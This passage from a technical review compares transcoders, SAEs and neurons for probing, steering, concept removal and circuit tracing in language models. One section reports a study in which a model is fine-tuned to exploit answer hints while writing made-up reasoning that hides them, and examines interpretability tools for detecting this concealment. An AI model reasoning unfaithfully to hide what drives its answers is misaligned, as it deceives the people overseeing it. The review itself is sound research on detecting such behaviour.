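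On Gemma 3 4B, the best single transcoder latent had an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.988, depending on the layer, compared with 0.854 to 0.891 for the best single neuron. With eight units, the scores were almost equal, at about 0.99 for latents and 0.985 for neurons. Judged by these scores alone, the neurons may seem to represent the phrases nearly as well as the latents do.

To check, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a large web corpus for the text that most strongly activates each chosen unit. This text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder latents and 0.0% for the neurons.

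A neuron can score well on this test without representing the phrase. A unit that detects only the second word separates the phrase from half of the negative texts and ties on the other half, which gives an AUC of 0.75. Two units, one for each word, are enough for a perfect score. Both fire on the phrase and only one fires on each kind of negative text, so a logistic regression can detect the phrase by adding their activations and setting a threshold, even though neither unit detects the phrase by itself.

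A unit that looks precise on such a test can also be nearly useless on ordinary text. The rarest phrases in the set occur about three times per million tokens. If a neuron fires on every occurrence of such a phrase and on 0.1% of other tokens, it will fire on about 1,000 other tokens for every three occurrences of the phrase.

Transcoders have the same problem. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder and one trained with a Matryoshka objective had about the same AUC, but the text that activated a chosen latent most strongly contained the phrase for only 2.6% of the ordinary transcoder's latents, compared with 21.7% of the Matryoshka transcoder's. The figure was 20.1% for neurons in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. This check is strict because it uses only the single strongest text, but it shows differences that don't appear in the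 probe scores.

A high probe score therefore shows that the chosen units carry enough information to separate the two sets of texts, but not that any of them stands for the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar cases among SAE latents. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French texts, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Another separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

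### Detecting faulty and hidden reasoning

Two studies have used transcoders to detect things that someone overseeing a model might want to know. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced every MLP layer with a transcoder and built an attribution graph for each step, which shows how the active latents influence one another and the output. They trained a classifier on summary statistics of the graph, such as the number of active latents and the strength of their influence.

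| Task | Graph classifier (AUC) | Best baseline (AUC) | Logistic regression on activations (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| School maths problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

The improvement is large, but the classifier is not ready for practical use. Catching 95% of the arithmetic errors would mean also flagging 37% of the correct steps. The classifier also transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on the school problems, below a baseline that needs no training. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too resource-intensive for routine checking.

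The comparison is also uneven because most of the baselines were not trained on the task. The only trained baseline was a logistic regression on activations averaged over the step, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that stronger ways of combining activations across tokens can make a large difference. The result supports using attribution graphs for this task, but because the study includes no SAEs, it provides little evidence about whether transcoder latents are better detectors than SAE latents.

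In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar (2026) used reconstruction error to detect changes from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with reinforcement learning to exploit hints about the right answer in multiple-choice questions while writing made-up reasoning. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hints. They then applied cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) from Gemma Scope 2, which were trained on the original model, to the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning has probably changed the computation where the CLTs reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations badly.

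The largest changes were at layers 20 to 23. Two CLT latents, at layers 12 and 15, fired on every test prompt in the fine-tuned model and never in the original, so they were candidates for part of the hiding mechanism. But fine-tuning had also changed the format of the answers, and the CLTs could not separate this harmless change from the use of hints. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change.

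That limit weakens another finding. The pattern of extra error was almost the same for right and wrong hints (a correlation of 0.971), and Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has a general concealment mechanism that doesn't depend on the hint's content. But if most of the change is common to all prompts, the two patterns would correlate strongly even if the model handled right and wrong hints quite differently. The two latents could also be responding to the new format. Comparing the two models' activations directly, without a dictionary, would be a natural baseline for locating the changed layers.

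## Steering and removing concepts

Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. Probing and explanation scores depend on where a latent fires, but steering depends mainly on the vector the latent writes. A dictionary can therefore do well on probing and explanation and still steer badly.

### Editing one latent

To steer with a transcoder, a researcher picks latent $i$, which has activation $z$ at the current token, and gives it a new value $z'$. Setting $z'$ to zero switches the latent off, and a large $z'$ amplifies it. The edited transcoder could simply replace the MLP layer, but that would bring in its reconstruction error too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this with SAEs by adding back whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The same step works for a transcoder. If $y$ is the real layer's output, the edited output is

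$$y' = \text{TC}_{z'}(x) + \big(y - \text{TC}_{z}(x)\big) = y + (z' - z)\,d_i.$$

The other latents, the bias and (in a skip transcoder) $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ appear in both transcoder terms and cancel. If the layer writes $(3, 1)$ and the latent's decoder vector is $(1, 0)$, raising the latent from 2 to 5 changes the output to $(6, 1)$, however badly the transcoder reconstructs the layer. The lower error of skip transcoders therefore has no direct effect on this kind of edit, and could help only if training with a skip path leads to better latents.

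Many steering methods don't use the encoder and add a fixed multiple of $d_i$ at every token. Since the MLP output is added to the residual stream, this is the same as adding $d_i$ to the stream just after the layer, where a residual-stream SAE can also write. So for adding a concept, the dictionaries differ only in their decoder directions. There is some reason to expect good directions from transcoders, because in *Sparse Transformer* their decoder vectors were closer than the SAE's to what the layer's neurons add to the stream.

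Finding the right latent to steer with is harder with a transcoder, because what a latent detects can differ from what it writes. For example, a latent might fire on an opening bracket and write a direction that makes a closing bracket more likely. Someone who amplified it to get more opening brackets would make closing brackets more likely instead.

### What zeroing a latent leaves behind

For removing a concept, it matters how much of the concept passes through the latent. Let $v$ be a unit vector that stands for the concept, and measure everything along $v$ at one token. Earlier layers have written an amount $p$. The MLP layer then adds its own contribution, which a skip transcoder splits into a part from $W_{\text{skip}}$, a part from the latent, and a reconstruction error $r$. If the skip part is $s$ and the latent part is $\ell$, the stream after the layer contains

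$$p + s + \ell + r,$$

and switching the latent off leaves $p + s + r$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p = 6$, $s = 2.5$, $\ell = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, which total 10. Suppose also that a plain transcoder would represent 3.5 of the layer's 4 units in a latent, and that a residual-stream SAE represents 9 of the stream's 10 units in a latent.

| Edit | Removed | Left in the stream |
|---|---|---|
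| Zero the skip transcoder's latent | 1 | 9 |
| Zero the plain transcoder's latent | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Zero the whole MLP layer's output | 4 | 6 |
| Zero the residual-stream SAE's latent | 9 | 1 |

Most of the difference comes from where the dictionary is applied. Even if an SAE or transcoder for this MLP layer reconstructs the output perfectly, zeroing the concept's latents leaves at least 6 units, because those were already in the residual stream before the layer. The skip path makes removal harder still because it carries part of what the layer adds, and zeroing latents doesn't remove that part. It can also make the edit overshoot. In the earlier example of a layer that computes $|x_1|\,v$, zeroing the skip transcoder's latent turned $3v$ into $-3v$.

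Giving a latent a negative activation can also cancel what other components wrote. If the stream holds 10 units of a concept's direction $v$ and the latent writes exactly $v$, lowering its activation from 1 to −9 cancels all 10. But on a token where earlier layers had written only 2 units and the total was 6, the same edit would leave −4. Subtracting $(v \cdot x)\,v$ from the stream vector $x$ removes the amount present on each token. This needs only the direction $v$, which could come from a few labelled examples rather than a dictionary. Later layers may write the concept again.

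### Erasure tests designed for SAEs

Paulo and colleagues suggest that transcoder latents may be useful for steering, but they report no steering test. They left out SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests because, they say, these require the latents to contain all the information at a position in the residual stream.

Two of the tests remove concepts by setting latents to zero. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a linear probe trained to recognise a person's profession, which also relies on gender because the two were correlated in its training data. The test zeroes a small set of latents related to gender, typically 20, and measures how far the probe's accuracy on profession moves towards that of an unbiased probe. A score of 1 means that it reaches the unbiased probe's accuracy. Targeted Probe Perturbation uses several classes, each with its own probe. It zeroes the latents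 most relevant to one class and checks whether that class's probe becomes less accurate while the others stay accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing because it removes a concept only if the chosen latents hold all of it. Pushing a few latents far enough can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. Requiring the latents to hold the whole concept is sensible for a residual-stream SAE, which has to rebuild the whole stream from its latents, but makes much less sense for a transcoder. Adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ gives a dictionary with the right output for the test, but in the numerical example 8.5 of the 9.5 reconstructed units would then bypass the latents. The resulting low score would depend mostly on the route the concept takes through the model, and very little on how cleanly the latents separate it from other concepts.

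The objection is weaker for the unlearning test, because the latents don't need to capture all the information at a position. Researchers pick latents that fire often on biology texts related to dangerous knowledge and rarely on Wikipedia, then clamp them to negative values whenever they fire. The edit succeeds if accuracy drops sharply on questions about dangerous biology and changes little on general-knowledge questions. The edit formula above would apply to a transcoder without changes. A comparison would have to try many clamp values for each dictionary, since the same value removes different amounts at different sites. The model must also already know the material, and Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets.

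### Intervention scores for a plain transcoder

Ye and colleagues ran some of SAEBench's intervention tests on a plain transcoder at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Besides Spurious Correlation Removal, they used RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change a single fact about a city. For example, RAVEL encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and learns which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The causality score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same.

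| Score | SAE on MLP output | Plain transcoder | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 |
| RAVEL causality | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The SAE's lead in the first row is well within the reported uncertainty, which is ±0.19 for the SAE and ±0.18 for the transcoder. Ye and colleagues call this test highly unstable, and Chanin's audit recommended dropping it.

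The RAVEL scores are even weaker evidence of which dictionary is better, because almost all the edits failed. They changed the intended fact in 0.2% of cases for the SAE and 1.0% for the transcoder. An edit that does nothing has an isolation score of 1 and a causality score of 0, so the SAE's higher isolation score may mean only that its edits had less effect.

### A direct steering comparison

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compared steering with SAEs, transcoders and CLTs on eight language models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B. They trained each dictionary on the same billion tokens with five random seeds. For each concept, they averaged the latent activations separately over positive and negative examples, took the difference, and added a multiple of it to the latents at every layer.

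A method can look effective just because it is applied more strongly, so each method's strength was adjusted until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token. Sentiment steering was measured by the change in a classifier's probability that a 50-token continuation was positive, averaged over steering in both directions. The table also includes an end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's predictions.

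| Model | Plain SAE | Transcoder | TopK SAE | CLT | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.124 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.146 | 0.155 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.139 | 0.148 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.171 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.146 | 0.155 | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.115 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.158 |

The transcoder beat the plain SAE on all eight models but lost to the TopK SAE on the four shown here. If the transcoder kept the L1 penalty of the original design by Dunefsky and colleagues, its activation function could explain why it lost to the TopK SAE, and a TopK transcoder might do better. When inserted at a single layer, the transcoder also distorted the model's predictions less than the TopK SAE did, but it did not steer better.

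We can learn little about ordinary transcoders from this comparison. The "transcoder" here predicts the whole residual stream after the next layer, including what attention adds, instead of an MLP layer's output. Its input is a single token position, so it lacks the information that attention brings in from other tokens, while the SAE encodes the stream after attention has acted. If this description is taken literally, a model with such maps at every layer would have no working attention. Yet Kaneko and colleagues report that inserting them throughout GPT-2 Large raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by only 11.8%, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

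The result on their second task, choosing true answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark, is also doubtful because the units are unclear. The transcoder's reported accuracy gain on GPT-2 Large is 0.332. If that is a fraction, the gain is 33 percentage points, which is surprisingly large for such a small change in the model's predictions. If it means 0.332 percentage points, the gain is about half a question out of the 163 in the test set. The sentiment results are easier to interpret, but they don't include a skip transcoder or a steering vector computed without a dictionary.

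### Simple baselines for steering

That last omission matters because SAEs have done poorly against simple baselines. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of residual-stream SAE latents. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for testing it.

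A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing in the concept if the result is gibberish.

| Method | Average steering score |
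|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (lightweight fine-tuning) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 |

The difference-of-means method takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. It needs labelled examples but no dictionary. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected the concept in those same examples didn't help, with a score of 0.157. The linear probe was one of the worst methods for steering even though it was one of the best for detecting concepts. A transcoder's higher explanation scores are therefore weak evidence that it will steer well.

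Wu and colleagues partly blame the latents' descriptions for the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by labelling latents of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by how often each latent fired in the tagged posts, kept the best 50 pairs, and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several forums the SAEs came close to LoRA's AxBench score but stayed below prompting. However, the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, so the new concepts may be easier, which could account for part of the SAEs' gain. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the SAEs also closed most of the gap with prompting in how well the output included the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain.

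SAE steering sometimes performs better than difference of means. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) found that it beat difference of means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on IF-Eval, an instruction-following test. Xie used only the most relevant latent because many of the other top latents tracked punctuation. Xie also reduced the steering strength from token to token, because constant steering often made the model repeat single words. These choices can affect results as much as the dictionary does, so a fair test of transcoders would have to tune every method equally.

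### Suppressing concepts in an image model

The clearest evidence that editing transcoder latents can change outputs comes from image generation. Mazur and colleagues multiplied a latent's activation by a constant and replaced the MLP layer with the transcoder, so unlike the edit formula above, their interventions also introduce reconstruction error. Multiplying the latents for "cat" by −60 removed the cat from 88.9% of images. In another test, suppressing the cat latents during the first two of four denoising steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

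They also tried to correct the model's tendency to make certain objects red, such as a stop sign that the prompt describes as white. They always suppressed the same latent for red and compared four methods of choosing three more latents to suppress with it. An annotator judged 240 images from each method without knowing which method had produced them.

| Additional latents | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
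|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only the latent for red | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the latent for red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from an attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Latents chosen with the graph did better than those chosen by co-activation at producing the right colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects. They failed on a blue strawberry, where suppressing the associations with red removed the strawberry in all 30 images. Three of the selection methods use only activations and would work equally well with an SAE. Mazur and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders on reconstruction but not on steering, so it's unclear whether SAE latents would have done worse.

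The multipliers, −80 in the colour test, are far outside the latents' normal range. They may need to be this large because each latent carries only part of its concept and has to cancel the rest, as in the calculation above. Later layers that restore the concept could also make large multipliers necessary.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies steers a language model with a skip transcoder or compares an ordinary MLP transcoder with both an SAE on the same layer and a difference-of-means vector. *Gemma Scope 2* already provides most of the dictionaries needed for such a test. The transcoders, with and without the skip path, should have the same width and L0 as the SAEs, and every method should write to the residual stream at the same point, just after the MLP layer.

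The choice of concepts could easily bias the result. A list drawn from SAE descriptions, like AxBench's, favours SAEs because each concept has an SAE latent by construction. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) faces a similar problem in comparing SAEs with another way of decomposing MLP activations. The two methods find different concepts, so it trains a separate difference-of-means baseline on each method's concepts. A transcoder test could also train a baseline on each method's concepts, and add a third list written without reference to any dictionary. For each concept, the test would use one set of labelled texts to choose the latents and compute the difference of means, and held-out prompts to evaluate them. Latents should be chosen by their effect on the output as well as by where they fire.

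Each method would then run at many strengths, giving a curve of concept score against fluency. Comparing the methods at equal fluency would prevent one from scoring higher just because it was applied more strongly. The comparison should also include prompting, because most users would try it first.

Removal needs a separate test, with subtracting the concept's direction from the residual stream as the baseline. After each edit, a newly trained probe at a later layer would show whether the concept was still readable, and the model's answers would show whether the model still used it. Results for zeroing and negative clamping should be reported separately, as should results for transcoders with and without the skip path. If the skip path carries concepts past the latents, zeroing latents should remove less of the concept with a skip transcoder than with a plain one, even though the skip transcoder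 reconstructs the layer better.

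## Tracing circuits and intervening on them

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing an acronym. To trace one with a dictionary, researchers work out how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues developed transcoders for this purpose. Simple algebra gives some reason to prefer them to SAEs for circuit tracing.

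### The link between two latents

Take latent $i$ in one layer's transcoder and latent $j$ in a later layer's. Before its activation function, latent $j$ has the value $e_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $x$ is the stream at the later layer. The stream is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have written, and latent $i$ has written $z_i\,d_i$. Its direct contribution to latent $j$ is therefore

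$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The activation $z_i$ changes from input to input, but the factor $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights. If $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $e_j = (0.5, 2)$, the factor is 0.5, so latent $i$ contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and 0.5 when its activation is 1. A researcher can rank every earlier latent by this factor without running the model on any text. The same calculation works for tokens, with a token's embedding in place of $d_i$. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably fires on Eastern European surnames.

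Now suppose latent $i$ belongs to an SAE on a real MLP layer's input and latent $j$ to an SAE on the layer's output. The usual estimate of the contribution multiplies the activation by a slope:

$$z_i\,\big(e_j^{\top} J(x)\,d_i\big).$$

Here $J(x)$ is the real layer's local map, which changes with the input, so the second factor is no longer fixed. For example, suppose a layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)\,v$, and the two SAE latents represent $x_1$ and $v$. The slope between them is 1 at $x = (3, 1)$ but 0 at $x = (3, 5)$. A researcher who saw only the first input might conclude that $x_1$ always drives $v$. Averaging the slope over many inputs gives a general figure, but doesn't show how much the link matters on any one input.

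A transcoder for this layer could have one latent with encoder vector $(1, -1)$ and decoder vector $v$. An earlier latent that writes $(1, 0)$ has a link of 1 to this latent on every input. The value of $x_2$ still matters, but it now helps determine whether the transcoder latent fires, which the researcher can observe directly.

Attention and normalisation complicate the formula. If an attention head carries the signal from another token, the contribution becomes $z_i\,s\,(e_j^{\top} W_{OV}\,d_i)$, where $s$ is how strongly the head attends to that token and $W_{OV}$ is the fixed matrix it applies to what it copies. Dunefsky and colleagues take $s$ from the prompt and don't try to explain it. They treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant measured on the prompt. So the part of the link that doesn't depend on the input is fixed only up to these scale factors.

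A large fixed link may also never matter in practice. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and looked at their links over about 150 million tokens. Even among extremely large positive links, many joined latents that never fired together. Weighting the links by how often the latents fire together made them easier to interpret but greatly changed their ranking. It also brings back the dependence on data that the fixed factor was supposed to avoid.

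The SAE estimate's one advantage is that it measures the real layer. A transcoder's links are exact, but they describe a substitute for that layer. Slopes can still mislead about the real layer, however. If a gated neuron computes $x_1^2$, then at $x_1 = 3$ its output is 9 and its slope is 6, so activation times slope attributes 18 to $x_1$, twice the neuron's output.

### The extra term from a skip path

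In a skip transcoder, what latent $i$ writes can also pass through the $W_{\text{skip}}$ of any layer between it and latent $j$. With one layer in between, and leaving out attention and normalisation, the contribution is

$$z_i\,e_j^{\top}(I + W_{\text{skip}})\,d_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + z_i\,\big(e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i\big).$$

The first term is the direct link, and the second is the path through the intermediate layer's skip matrix. If $W_{\text{skip}}$ is half the identity matrix and the direct contribution is 2, the skip path adds 1. The attribution is still linear in $z_i$, and the new factor still depends only on the weights. Normalisation divides $W_{\text{skip}}$ by the size of the stream vector at that layer. The researcher again measures this size on the prompt and holds it fixed.

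With several layers in between, $(I + W_{\text{skip}})$ is replaced by a product of such factors, one per layer. Ten intermediate layers give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes, because the signal can either pass through each skip matrix or bypass it. The sum over all routes is easy to compute, but a single number for the link doesn't show which layers changed the signal. A plain transcoder would have to use latents for the same linear computation, and those latents would appear in the circuit as separate steps.

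### Guessing a latent's meaning from its circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with nine blind case studies. They picked random latents from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one detects without seeing any text that activates it. They could refer to prompts only by number when computing activations and circuits. Their algorithm started from the chosen latent, found the largest contributions to it from earlier latents and attention heads, kept the top few, and repeated the search from those.

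For one latent, the circuit led back to first-layer latents for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening bracket a few tokens earlier. These inputs suggested that the latent fires on semicolons in academic citations, and the text confirmed this.

They counted five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One successful guess was that a latent is largely uninterpretable but sometimes fires on Cyrillic text. In one failure, they guessed that the latent fired on phrases like "with a total estimated", but it responded to its local context in a way that had no such simple description. Seven of the nine studies also hid which first-layer latents were active, since these often reveal the words of the prompt. The results show that the links carry information about meaning, but the team judged its own guesses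 and didn't attempt the same exercise with SAEs.

The case studies also revealed an error in the transcoders. One latent fires on "caught" as a participle, with an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. This removed most of the distinction between the two uses, so a circuit built from those transcoders could not fully explain how the latent distinguishes them. The citation latent kept its meaning, but its activation on a test citation fell from about 12.5 to 4.9.

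### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Earlier researchers had traced much of this behaviour to the MLP at layer 10 and studied its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with a transcoder on 100 prompts, one for each two-digit starting year. They measured the total probability of later years minus the total probability of the starting year and earlier ones.

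Their method identified the same MLP layer and an attention head that feeds it. The most important latents fired on starting years in a certain range and raised the output scores of the years that follow. This account is much simpler than one based on neurons. They compared latents with neurons by ranking each set by how much its activations varied over the prompts, keeping only the top $k$, and setting the rest to zero. Recovering most of the model's performance took only a handful of latents but many more neurons. Even the full transcoder did not quite match the original model.

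With up to 23 latents, the transcoder outperformed the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, and leaving it out avoided the drop. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this latent hurts performance because it raises all years about equally. That can't be the whole explanation, because they calculate probabilities among the 100 year tokens only, and adding the same amount to all 100 scores doesn't change those probabilities. The latent might instead enlarge the residual stream vector, so that the final normalisation shrinks the differences between years, or it might affect the last layer. Whatever the cause, including a latent that varies a lot on a task can make the reconstruction of the task worse.

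The comparison may also favour the transcoder somewhat. Zeroing its latents presumably leaves its decoder bias, which can supply part of the layer's average output, while zeroing neurons removes that average. Setting the unused neurons to their mean activations instead of zero would make the comparison fairer.

### Replacing every MLP layer at once

Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach to whole models in 2025. They trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then built a replacement model in which the CLT's output replaces every MLP layer's output and attention runs as usual. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

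That replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right, so the replacement got half of them wrong. The test also excluded the easiest prompts, where the original gave the correct token a probability of 80% or more, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) matched the original model more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents did. The CLT also has many more decoder weights, but with equal training compute, CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others. Ameisen and colleagues also compared both kinds of transcoder with the model's own neurons, setting all activations below a threshold to zero. Both clearly beat the neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability.

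The main drawback of CLTs is the compute needed to train them. The team estimates that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, and one with 5 million latents for the 9B model about 3,800 hours. Later work has therefore not always used them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in Qwen 3 models with per-layer transcoders of 163,840 latents each, although CLTs are generally sparser at the same reconstruction error.

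### How an attribution graph works

Because a replacement model is wrong so often, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed in the corrected version. At every layer and token, they also add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's output. The corrected model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

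An attribution graph describes this corrected model. Its nodes are the active latents, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. Its edges are direct contributions, calculated as in the formula for two latents but summed over all the layers a CLT latent writes to. The edges into a latent, plus its bias, add up to its value before the activation function.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

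$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other over paths of all lengths. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500. On one acronym prompt it left 55 nodes, which is few enough to read.

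Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5)/1.8 \approx 0.67$.

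On one prompt, the CLT graph and the graph from per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the per-layer graph. Much of that gap may come from path length. If every step loses a fifth of its input to error nodes, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%. On another prompt, an analogy between capitals and countries, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph had a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, all of which the CLT replaced with latents in layer 1.

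Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out steps in the model's computation. In the per-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model works that way.

### Why an exact graph can still be wrong

The corrected model would match the original on its prompt with any dictionary, because the error nodes supply whatever the dictionary misses. Even a dictionary that always outputs zero would give an exact match, because the error nodes would supply the entire MLP contribution.

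Error nodes have no inputs, so they stay constant when a researcher edits an earlier latent, and the graph can then mispredict the edit's effect. Suppose a layer writes 10 units along a direction, of which the transcoder supplies 4 and the error node 6. If an upstream edit halves both the real layer's output and the transcoder's, the layer now writes 5 units, but the transcoder plus the error node gives $2 + 6 = 8$. Even a transcoder with no error on ordinary text could reach the right output by different steps from the layer's, so only interventions on the original model can test the graph's causal claims.

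### What the perturbation checks found

Ameisen and colleagues checked individual graphs by changing groups of related latents in the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit of the sum and others compute its approximate size. Setting the latents for "ends in 6" to the negative of their normal values made the model answer 98 instead of 95. This changed the last digit but not the tens digit, as expected from the graph.

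They also checked the 18-layer model more broadly. Over 20 prompts, they removed each latent in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later latents. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A latent's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

These results are encouraging, but they partly follow from the method. With attention patterns frozen, editing one latent will almost certainly affect a latent it directly feeds, because the graph and the edit use the same decoder and encoder vectors. The harder test is whether the effects then spread through further layers as the graph predicts.

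A separate check compared how the corrected model and the original respond to the same perturbation. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, even a change of the ideal size would have an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of this error comes from the direction of the change. Agreement got much worse over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error but did no better on this check, and in some respects did worse. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines and a lower squared error after one layer, but their errors grew slightly faster after that.

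The case studies also used settings that made effects easier to find. The team usually edited several latents together, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. These experiments support a rough account of which groups of latents matter, but not the exact weight of every edge.

Some graphs miss the important step. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, because the attention pattern is treated as fixed. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B but not how it identified the right answer. For a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words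 were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when the model's answer depends on a latent having been switched off.

### Graphs with skip connections

McDougall and colleagues tested whether skip connections make these graphs more compact. They built graphs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", using per-layer transcoders and CLTs, each with and without a skip connection. They added up the latents' influence on the output, starting with the most influential. CLTs needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders to reach a given share of the total, and adding the skip connection reduced the number of latents needed for both.

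This result comes from a single prompt, which closely resembles one of the acronym examples from Ameisen and colleagues. The count of latents excludes the skip matrices, so a smaller graph may only mean that some of the computation has moved from the latents into the edges. McDougall and colleagues don't report whether graphs with a skip also predict the effects of interventions better, which would be stronger evidence in their favour.

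### Circuits from SAEs

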